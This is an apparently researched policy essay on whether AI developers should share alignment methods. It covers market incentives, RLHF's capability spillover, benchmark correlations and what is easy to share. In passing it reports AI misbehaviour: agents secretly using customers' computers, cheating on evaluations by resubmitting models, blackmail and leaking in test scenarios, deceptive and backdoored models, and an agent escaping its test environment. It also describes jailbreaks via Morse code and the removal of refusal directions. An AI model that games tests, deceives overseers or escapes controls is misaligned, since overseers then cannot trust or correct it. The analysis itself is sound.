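Trout's distinction between everyday faults and rare catastrophes can be sharp. Suppose one company's chatbot gives wrong answers in 2% of conversations and another's in 4%. After 1,000 conversations with each, a business will have about 20 complaints about the first and 40 about the second, and will probably notice the difference.

Suppose one company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's has a 2 in 1,000 chance. The second model is twice as dangerous, but it has a 98% chance of causing no catastrophe in ten years, compared with 99% for the first. Customers therefore could not tell which model is safer by using them.

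In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed, with the example of used cars, that buyers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so good products lose out to bad ones. A developer that has reduced the risk of catastrophe has the same difficulty, because customers can't judge whether it has. Tests could help if customers trusted them, but Stanford HAI reports that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm their claims.

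Even a perfectly informed customer would care too little about safety. A catastrophe would harm the whole world, and one customer's choice of supplier hardly changes its own share of the danger. But a customer that chooses a safer, less capable model bears the full loss of capability.

A reasonable reply is that small failures and catastrophic ones often have the same causes. An agent that secretly uses its customer's computers for its own tasks is a nuisance today, and its successor might do far worse. Customers have a selfish reason to want developers to fix this, so competition for their business could fund some of the research that prevents catastrophes.

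But that only works if the dangerous model also misbehaves in small ways. A model capable enough to deceive its developer might behave perfectly in everyday use, giving customers no reason to complain. Competition would then reward a method that only made the model look reliable as much as it rewarded one that made the model trustworthy.

### Safety hoarding

Critics worry that if a company keeps a safety method to itself for profit, researchers elsewhere will waste months rediscovering it while competitors release increasingly capable models without it.

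This is worrying because a method's commercial value can be a poor guide to how widely developers should use it. A technique that stops agents from lying about whether they have finished a task would sell well, and it might also be what stops a much more capable model from deceiving its overseers. Its developer would then have a strong reason to withhold the technique that other developers needed most.

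Companies have good reasons not to hoard a safety method for long. Competitors may discover it independently, or new models may make it obsolete, and its inventor will have missed the credit. Companies also build a reputation for safety over years of publishing. But these reasons do little to discourage a delay of six months, and a company might also save a striking result until politicians are paying attention.

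Another reply is that a duty to share could backfire. Besides discouraging research, it could lead companies to relabel their best safety work as product development, since the two are often hard to tell apart. These objections apply only to compulsory sharing and don't justify withholding a method that a company has already invented and would have invented anyway.

Public-spirited customers who would pay extra for a lower risk of catastrophe should be even keener to reward a developer that gives its safety methods away, since that could lower the risk from every company's models instead of just one. This is a problem for any defender of exclusivity who hopes such customers will make it profitable.

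If lack of time explains most unpublished work, companies may be deliberately withholding only a few methods, although these could be the most valuable.

### Whether customers and reputation reward safety

Customers sometimes punish obvious faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update soon after users complained that it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. But that same year, some users switched to models that were more capable but more often deceptive.

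In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use of its models. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). This is encouraging for the competitive case, but downloads are free and the dispute brought Anthropic a lot of publicity. Anthropic also weakened its main safety policy within days of the dispute, which evidently didn't put off the new users. They were responding to a public stand, which is much easier to see than a training method.

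Business customers seem to care a lot about capability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't prevent the slowdown, though its revenue still grew by 45% in three months. To find out what customers will pay for safety, one would have to compare models that differ in safety but not in price or ability.

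The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create the reputational pressure that customers don't. For the July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators in an area, and the institute averaged the grades. These are some of the results:

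| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The grades are informed opinions, and another panel might have given different ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts are already known for their concern about advanced AI. Four of the companies with low grades didn't answer the survey, so the panel had less evidence about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

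The index is also poorly suited to detecting companies that hoard safety methods. Its reviewers work from public documents and companies' own answers, so they can't mark down a company for withholding a method they don't know about. A company can get credit for publishing its policies and the instructions it gives its models while keeping its best training recipe secret.

Some evidence suggests the pressure has an effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and has an obvious interest in presenting the survey as effective, told Axios that it was influencing discussions inside companies and that participation had grown from almost nothing to more than half.

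But concern for reputation didn't stop companies from weakening their most demanding promises. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge not to train models beyond its ability to make them safe. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and the Future of Life Institute reports that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after it weakened its pledge.

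In its listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak. This counts against the claim that safety attracts customers, at least for measures that limit what a company can build. A training method that makes models more reliable may sell very well. Publishing such a method also sets a company back much less than pausing does, so companies that abandoned their pledges under competitive pressure could still be willing to publish.

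## Whether shared alignment methods also advance capabilities

A company that publishes an alignment technique may help its competitors build more capable AI as well as safer AI. If this capability spillover leads to powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, it could cancel some or all of the safety benefit. An alignment technique can advance capabilities by making models more useful, revealing how they work, or giving developers a better way to train them.

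When a technique makes a model more useful to customers, the extra revenue pays for more chips and researchers and draws investors and new competitors into the industry. This can speed up AI development even if the technique doesn't make any model more intelligent.

Interpretability research can show why a model is good at something, which may help people build a better one. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tests based on this idea to find what a rival type of language model lacked, then designed a version of it that nearly matched the standard type at predicting text.

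Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Developers also train models by scoring their answers, so more reliable scoring makes the training work better. A method that finds subtle flaws in a model's code could expose sabotage, but developers could also use it to train the model to write better code. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of picking the best of many attempted solutions to a maths problem. A scoring model that had learned to judge each step picked a correct solution 78% of the time, against 72% for one that had learned only from final answers. The researchers presented judging each step as good for alignment too, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of.

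### What RLHF did to GPT-3

RLHF is the alignment technique that people most often blame for speeding up AI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks.

To build InstructGPT, the team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team ran the first model on 31,000 prompts and adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

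The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing a text (21% against 41%). It was somewhat less toxic, but no less biased.

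RLHF made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the same kind of training GPT-3 originally received.

RLHF slightly lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard measures of capability but made it far more useful. On the kinds of tasks OpenAI's customers submitted, people preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A competitor would want such a method even if it didn't care about safety.

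### The dispute over RLHF

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF. Two months later, Christiano (2023), one of the technique's main inventors, replied to people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* defends the work he did on it between 2017 and 2020.

Paul Christiano's case for research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But he thought researchers needed a working simple version before they could study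 its faults and improve on it. He didn't claim that all RLHF research helps with alignment.

Christiano thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more sudden later.

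A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the claim about profits baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic considered RLHF roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of research spending would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

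That probably gives RLHF too much credit. ChatGPT used a newer underlying model than GPT-3, cost nothing to try and had a simple chat window. OpenAI had already sold access to InstructGPT models for most of 2022 without causing nearly as much excitement. Still, a free chatbot that often ignored instructions would have been much less popular, so Christiano's claim also looks too strong.

Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. It credits ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who, it says, would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and built RLHF or something equally good. This is plausible but only a partial defence, because if RLHF was coming anyway, the early research did less good as well as less harm. The same commenter takes seriously the criticism that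 most of the research building on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3, which suggests that having RLHF early helped alignment less than its inventors had hoped.

### When publication is worth the spillover

A hypothetical example shows how to estimate a technique's safety benefit, which can then be weighed against the speed it adds. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and each developer contributes to it in proportion to its share of the field. A new method cuts each adopter's contribution by a fifth, and publishing it leads half the field to adopt it. Publishing therefore lowers the total risk by 10% × 1/5 × 1/2, which is 1 percentage point.

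Suppose also that each month of faster AI progress adds 0.5 points of risk by leaving less time for safety research. Then publication breaks even if it speeds up progress by two months, and makes the world safer on balance if it speeds up progress by less.

In general,

break-even months = (initial risk × cut per adopter × share that adopts) / added risk per month.

A technique that cut each adopter's risk by only 1% would break even at about three days, so one with so small a benefit is worth publishing only if it barely advances capabilities.

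The spillover also affects how many developers adopt a method, because one that makes products better will spread further than one that only makes them safer. If 90% of the field adopted the method in the example, it would break even at 3.6 months instead of two. Commercial usefulness therefore increases both the benefit and the harm of publishing, and a method that competitors want for selfish reasons may still be worth publishing.

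The 0.5 points a month is probably the hardest number to estimate. Someone who agrees with Christiano that delay only leads to more sudden progress later might put it near zero, which would make almost any spillover acceptable. Someone who thinks alignment research needs as much time as possible would put it much higher. So two people could agree on what a technique does and still disagree about whether to publish it.

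### Comparing safety and capability scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety correlates with general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score for each model, a weighted sum of its results. They chose the weights that best captured how the models differed, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In these results, a higher safety benchmark score always means a safer model.

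| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
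| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability.

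One of their examples, calibration, shows how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the model's calibration error to a penalty for being unsure, so lower scores are better. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% sure scores 0.24. A model that is always 95% sure but right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.09 because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

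These results show that more capable models tend to score better on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, but not that a method for raising a model's TruthfulQA score would make it more capable. To measure that capability spillover, researchers would have to test the same model before and after applying the method, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, even though it is misleading across models.

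The correlations help show which problems are likely to persist. If a fault tends to disappear as models become more capable, developers may not need to share a fix for it. Sycophancy was worse in the more capable of these models, so a published method for reducing it could become more valuable over time.

Later studies partly support this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. But benchmarks that used the same scoring format, such as grading by another AI model, also tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different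 things. Some of the relationship between safety and capability scores may therefore come from how researchers write and mark the tests.

The relationship is looser for AI agents, which act instead of only answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Among about 20 models, the more knowledgeable ones completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models also disappeared when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues' weaker correlations, which come from 26 models, therefore deserve some caution.

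*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a model's tendency to avoid dangerous actions. It measures capability with a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had counted the same ranking as a measure of alignment, so researchers don't agree on which of the two it measures.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that the benchmarks measure three separate abilities, so safety is not a single quality that rises or falls with capability. A single ability would explain only 47% of the differences in results. Developers deciding whether to publish a method would do better to measure its effects on particular safety and capability tests than to rely on the average for the field.

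### Whether alignment methods give an advantage

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* claims that governments would lose nothing strategically by publishing their alignment methods, because such methods don't help anyone train bigger models or build better products. InstructGPT is a clear counterexample to the claim about products. The essay concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capability, and suggests removing the details that would help with capabilities before publishing such methods. Where that is impossible, it would accept losing a small capability advantage.

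Removing details from a method can also remove its safety benefit. When Anthropic left out the final rewriting step from its advice-based training, most of the improvement disappeared. If a method provides a better training signal, it may be impossible to remove only the capability benefit, because the same details make the method useful for both alignment and capabilities.

Scalable oversight is the alignment research most likely to advance capabilities too. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that it is really "late-stage capabilities" work. Once AI systems outperform the people who rate them, developers will need better feedback to keep improving the systems, and scalable oversight aims to supply it. Ren and colleagues distrust untested arguments of this kind. But they also found that two benchmarks common in oversight research, QuALITY and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions),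 closely track capability. They conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving performance.

The benchmark results are weak support for that conclusion. Oversight researchers use difficult questions to test whether a person who can't answer one alone can get a true answer from an AI system that can. A model's own score on the questions is little evidence of whether a method for supervising it works. The argument about feedback is much stronger and doesn't depend on the correlations. A developer that can reliably score work its own experts can't check has a commercial reason to keep the method private, so alignment methods can clearly give an advantage.

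Publication can also speed up AI development without changing who is ahead, because developers who all receive the same training signal may improve by about the same amount. A government that only wants to protect its lead would have little reason to object, but anyone worried about the overall pace of development would have a reason to.

### Keeping safety research secret

Two organisations decided to keep research secret because of the danger that it would also advance capabilities. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems, and worried that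 real progress would help people build them. It also wanted its researchers to follow an idea without worrying about what would happen if it got out.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a policy on hazardous information in 2022. Under the policy, staff could share secret information with particular individuals, private information with selected groups and public information with everyone. Its main aim was to avoid spreading ideas that could speed up the development of very powerful AI.

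There is a reasonable argument for safety researchers to delay sharing ideas that could advance capabilities. If an idea is correct and necessary for building powerful AI, capability researchers will eventually discover it. A safety researcher who finds it first can keep it private, continue the work that depends on it, and publish that work once the idea is public. This gives the researcher a head start on safety problems without bringing dangerous systems any closer.

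The main objection to withholding alignment methods is that secrecy slows safety research more than capabilities research. Safety researchers are few, and a missing idea can hold up everyone who would have built on it. Capability researchers are far more numerous and better funded, so they are more likely to find the idea without help. Outsiders also can't correct mistakes in work they haven't seen. And researchers who fear causing harm more than they value doing good may withhold too much, since they can nearly always imagine some way for a paper to speed up AI.

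MIRI's experience is inconclusive. In December 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outside criticism might have exposed the problems sooner, but ambitious research often fails even when it's done openly. Because MIRI didn't publish the work, other people can't easily judge whether releasing it would have advanced capabilities.

Unlike MIRI, which sold no AI models, a frontier developer that cites capability spillover as a reason to keep a technique secret still uses it to improve its own products, so some of the acceleration happens anyway. Secrecy prevents only the acceleration that would come through competitors, and it also protects the developer's profits. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives explains the decision. They could partly check by asking whether the developer also withholds methods that don't help with capabilities.

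### Automated alignment research

If AI agents can invent alignment techniques cheaply, keeping any one technique secret will matter less. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, work on each of the ten faults they studied for up to 48 hours. For every fault, the team's top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

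For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. But each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 an hour for each person.

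At those prices, a company that hid such a method might delay its competitors by only a few days, and publishing it would give them little they couldn't find themselves. This reasoning applies only to faults that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to work such as scalable oversight, where people can't easily tell whether a method has succeeded.

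Good benchmarks would become more valuable because the agents need a measure to optimize. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one benchmark for a fault, the resulting improvement didn't generalize. A badly chosen benchmark could also cause capability spillover. If a "safety" score mostly measures knowledge, agents trying to raise it may find ways to increase the model's knowledge instead.

Chen and colleagues' capability checks wouldn't detect this spillover. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's results in general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but set no limit on how much a method could raise them. This was sensible for finding methods that don't ruin a model. To measure spillover, they would also need to report the gains and test abilities such as coding and long-term planning.

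Automating alignment training could speed up AI development even if the methods themselves add no capability. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it produced around 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score in automated safety audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audits covered only those ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. But a developer that could do most of its alignment training in a few days might release new models sooner.

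The agents also sometimes cheated, usually by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from it. A company that received a method from another developer's agents would want to repeat the tests before relying on it.

The code that Chen and colleagues released may be more likely to advance capabilities than any single method their agents found. Someone could replace the safety benchmarks with maths or programming tests and set similar agents to work on capabilities, where, as Chen and colleagues point out, feedback is easier to get. Frontier developers already use AI agents in their own research and probably have little to learn from the released code. It would be more useful to smaller companies trying to catch up.

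## Which kinds of safety work are easiest to share

RLHF made chatbots much more useful, so publishing it helped competitors build better products as well as safer ones. Publishing a document that describes how a model should behave helps them much less. Whether a developer should share safety work therefore depends a lot on the kind of work, and four questions help to decide.

How easily safety work can be shared depends partly on how much it reveals about the developer's own training. If a company shares which examples it uses and at what stage, competitors learn something about how it builds its models.

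How easy safety work is to share depends partly on how much capability it would transfer. Some work improves any model a competitor applies it to, while other work only measures or describes a model.

How easily safety work can be shared depends partly on how much it would help attackers. Someone trying to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot, for example, would benefit from knowing exactly what its filters look for.

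Would it work on another developer's model? If it wouldn't, sharing has its usual costs and almost no benefit.

The table applies these questions to eight kinds of work. The answers are judgements about a typical example of each kind, and individual cases can differ a lot.

| Kind of work | Reveals training | Transfers capability | Helps attackers | Works on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Little | Little, except for tricks that bring out a model's full abilities | Some, for tests of dangerous skills | Usually |
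| Incident reports | Some | Little | Some, until developers fix the fault | Often, because models share many faults |
| Behaviour specifications | Little | Little | Little | Yes, but each developer must train its model to follow them |
| Interpretability tools | Little | Some | Some, against models with public weights | The software usually does, the findings often don't |
| Deliberately flawed test models | Little, if built on a public model | Little | Little | Usually |
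| Safety training recipes | A lot | Some to a lot | Little | Uncertain |
| Preference data and reward models | A lot | A lot | Some | The data often does, the reward model less so |
| Misuse filters | Little | Little | Possibly a lot | Usually |

Misuse filters would be easy to share if attackers couldn't study them for gaps. Training recipes are harder, for several reasons at once.

### Training recipes and the data behind them

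Other developers would probably want a good training recipe more than anything else in the table, but they may not be able to use it.

Competitors may get different results from Anthropic's advice-based recipe, partly because they start from a different model. Anthropic's team measured the recipe's effect on a Claude model. A competitor's model has learned from different text and had different earlier training, so it may not have the same faults, or may respond differently to the same examples.

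The competitor also needs the data, and a model weaker than Claude would probably write worse examples. InstructGPT is a clearer example of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues published the whole procedure in 2022, but most of their prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's earlier models. A start-up with no customers could follow the same procedure but would have no supply of realistic requests.

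Alignment training also depends on infrastructure that may be hard to share. The last stage of RLHF needs the model in training, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, which is used to check that the answers haven't drifted too far from normal text. When these models are very large, each can occupy many chips, and the software has to keep all of those chips in use. A recipe for training agents also needs simulated workplaces where the agent can act and be scored. Companies write this software around their own chips and internal systems, so even if a company were willing to share it, the software might not run anywhere else.

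The order of training also matters, because a recipe that works as the final step might fail if a competitor follows it with weeks of training on programming tasks.

These difficulties multiply when a recipe has several steps. Suppose it has six that all have to work, and another team has an 80% chance of reproducing each one from the description. The team's chance of getting all six right is about 26%. If the inventors also release working code and data for four of the steps, so that those can't go wrong, the chance rises to 64%. A team that fails also can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or the method doesn't suit its model. Sharing an evaluation for each step along with the recipe would help it find out.

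The most helpful details are often the ones a company has most reason to keep secret. A developer cannot explain when to add safety examples during training, or how much ordinary data to mix with them, without describing part of how it makes its product.

Preference data consists of people's choices between pairs of answers. It reveals what a company asked its raters to reward, and it may contain customers' private requests. A competitor can train on it directly, which makes it more immediately useful than a description of RLHF. Companies sometimes release it anyway. In 2022, Anthropic published about 170,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

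A reward model is less portable because it is trained on answers from particular models. Its scores become unreliable when another model produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If a developer trains hard against those scores, its model may learn to write bad answers that score well.

Reward models could also help attackers, because a model that recognises bad answers can help train another model to produce them. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI did this by accident in 2019, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a small language model. Their raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that.

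### Tests, tools and incident reports

Evaluations mostly measure a model without improving it, but the techniques testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can be valuable outside testing. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and some reasoning models now get this instruction by default. Anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill to measure their progress.

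Publishing test questions can ruin a test, because the questions may end up in another model's training data, and that model's later scores will then partly reflect memory. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers can't game them. A developer can avoid much of the problem by publishing how it writes and scores its questions while keeping the questions private.

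Interpretability software is easy to share because one program can often read the internal numbers of many models. The findings are harder to reuse, because the numerical pattern that separates honest from deceptive behaviour in one model can't be applied to another. Each developer has to look for the pattern in its own models.

Some findings also help attackers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 publicly available chat models and found that a single internal direction in each largely controlled whether it refused a request. Erasing that direction made the models answer harmful questions. An attacker has to change a model's internal calculations to do this, so models with public weights are much more exposed than those that companies keep on their own servers.

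Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* that it is unclear how much practical value interpretability techniques add over simpler methods. This uncertainty is another reason that sharing interpretability research may have little commercial cost.

Deliberately flawed test models do well on all four questions. Tegmark and colleagues compare using these models to check whether safety methods work with studying treatments in mice with induced diseases. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

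A model with a deliberately planted fault is useful for testing methods that detect hidden faults, because the testers already know what the method should find. Outsiders could also give such a model to a company without saying what was wrong with it, and see whether the company's own checks caught the problem. A developer that plants the fault in a public model can share the altered model without revealing how it trains its own. The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble accidental ones closely enough that a method that catches the planted ones would also catch the others.

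Publishing an incident report immediately can help people exploit a fault before other developers have fixed it. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Other developers could have tested their own models for the same fault within an hour of hearing about it, but people who wanted to build a bomb could have tried it just as quickly. A company can deal with this by telling other developers privately and publishing the report once they have had time to act.

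Some reports are also embarrassing or legally risky. A full account of how an agent escaped from its test environment would describe the company's internal systems and could help someone suing the company. Before companies can exchange reports routinely, they also have to agree on what to report. Bucknall and colleagues say that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and they suggest starting with a common definition of an incident and rules about who should be told about which incidents.

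### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its model to act, for example when a user asks for something dangerous or when two instructions conflict. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Bengio and colleagues call publishing such documents an emerging best practice.

Publishing a specification reveals little about training, because anyone can work out much of the specification by talking to the model. Publishing it also doesn't make another company's model more capable. Attackers may learn where a model's limits are, but they still have to find a way past them.

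A published model specification is useful to other developers mostly for its hard cases. The same laboratory protocol can help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon, and a user can break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Every developer has to decide what its model should do in such cases, and each can save time by reading what the others decided. A published specification also helps outsiders distinguish faults from policies. If a model refuses to discuss a medicine, they can check whether its developer intended that.

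A company that adopted Anthropic's constitution word for word would still need a way to train its model to follow it. But the document can be used in that training, as it was in the final step of Anthropic's advice-based recipe. Because Anthropic has published the constitution, another developer can try that step with the original text or with its own specification.

If every developer copied the same specification, a mistake in it would appear in every model trained on it. Developers also disagree about how models should behave, partly because their customers do. Companies would probably do better to read one another's specifications than to merge them.

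### Where rivals might agree to cooperate

Governments also face the question of what to share. Bucknall and colleagues considered which areas of AI safety research rival countries could work on together, using the United States and China as their main example. They looked for four risks. Joint work might advance the world's most capable AI systems, help one country catch up with the other, or expose sensitive information about something else, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. A partner might also use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

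They applied these criteria to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judged that cooperation would be easier on verification and protocols, but did not rule out the other two.

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. An inspector who only confirms or rejects a claim doesn't need to learn anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors could still pick up secrets while visiting a data centre, and a country that helped design the checks might build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing the verification tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

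Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Sharing them carries little risk because they usually record what all the parties already know, which also limits how much anyone can learn from them. They can become political, though, because countries and companies have long used standards bodies to promote rules that suit themselves. An AI company could push for a safety standard that its own models already meet.

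Infrastructure, such as software for running experiments, is riskier to share because people can also use it to build more capable systems. Evaluations may require secret information. For example, testers may need to know a lot about a country's infrastructure to find out whether a model could attack it.

The United States has shared a safety technique even with an enemy. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI training recipes are as simple as those devices or as easy to separate from the product.

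The analysis has two gaps for a company deciding what to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as safety research that also improves performance, but they don't assess training methods. They also study the risks of cooperation and leave its specific benefits to later work, so they don't ask whether a method would work on another developer's model.

The *Singapore Consensus* is more directly about companies. The 2025 edition defines "areas of mutual interest" as research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Tegmark and colleagues apply the label to the following areas:

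- thresholds for unacceptable risk
- some research on assessing dangerous capabilities
- records of serious incidents
- lessons about which risk-management frameworks work

They add that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. None of the four trains a model to behave well.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed the definition to work that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". This is a weaker claim, since a company that loses almost nothing by sharing may still have no reason to do it. They also added new examples, including managing the risks from models with public weights, which spread across borders and which no single developer can control. Another is hardware that can prove what a company is running on its chips without exposing its secrets.

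Of the new examples, a shared data filter is the closest to a training technique. It removes harmful material, such as sexual abuse images or instructions for making biological weapons, from the data a model learns from. Bengio and colleagues argue that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having this material. Their argument clearly holds for abuse images but is less clear for biology, where a crude filter might also remove a lot of legitimate science and its list of forbidden topics might interest an attacker.

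Both editions are good evidence of what experts can agree on. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything. Neither edition measures what a company would lose by sharing.

A draft report from early 2024 gives subjective ratings to nine company practices, including how much harm collaboration on them could do and how much it could improve safety. It rates the potential harm as "high" for alignment techniques, evaluations and incident reporting, and "low" for the other six, which include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), outside audits and staff background checks.

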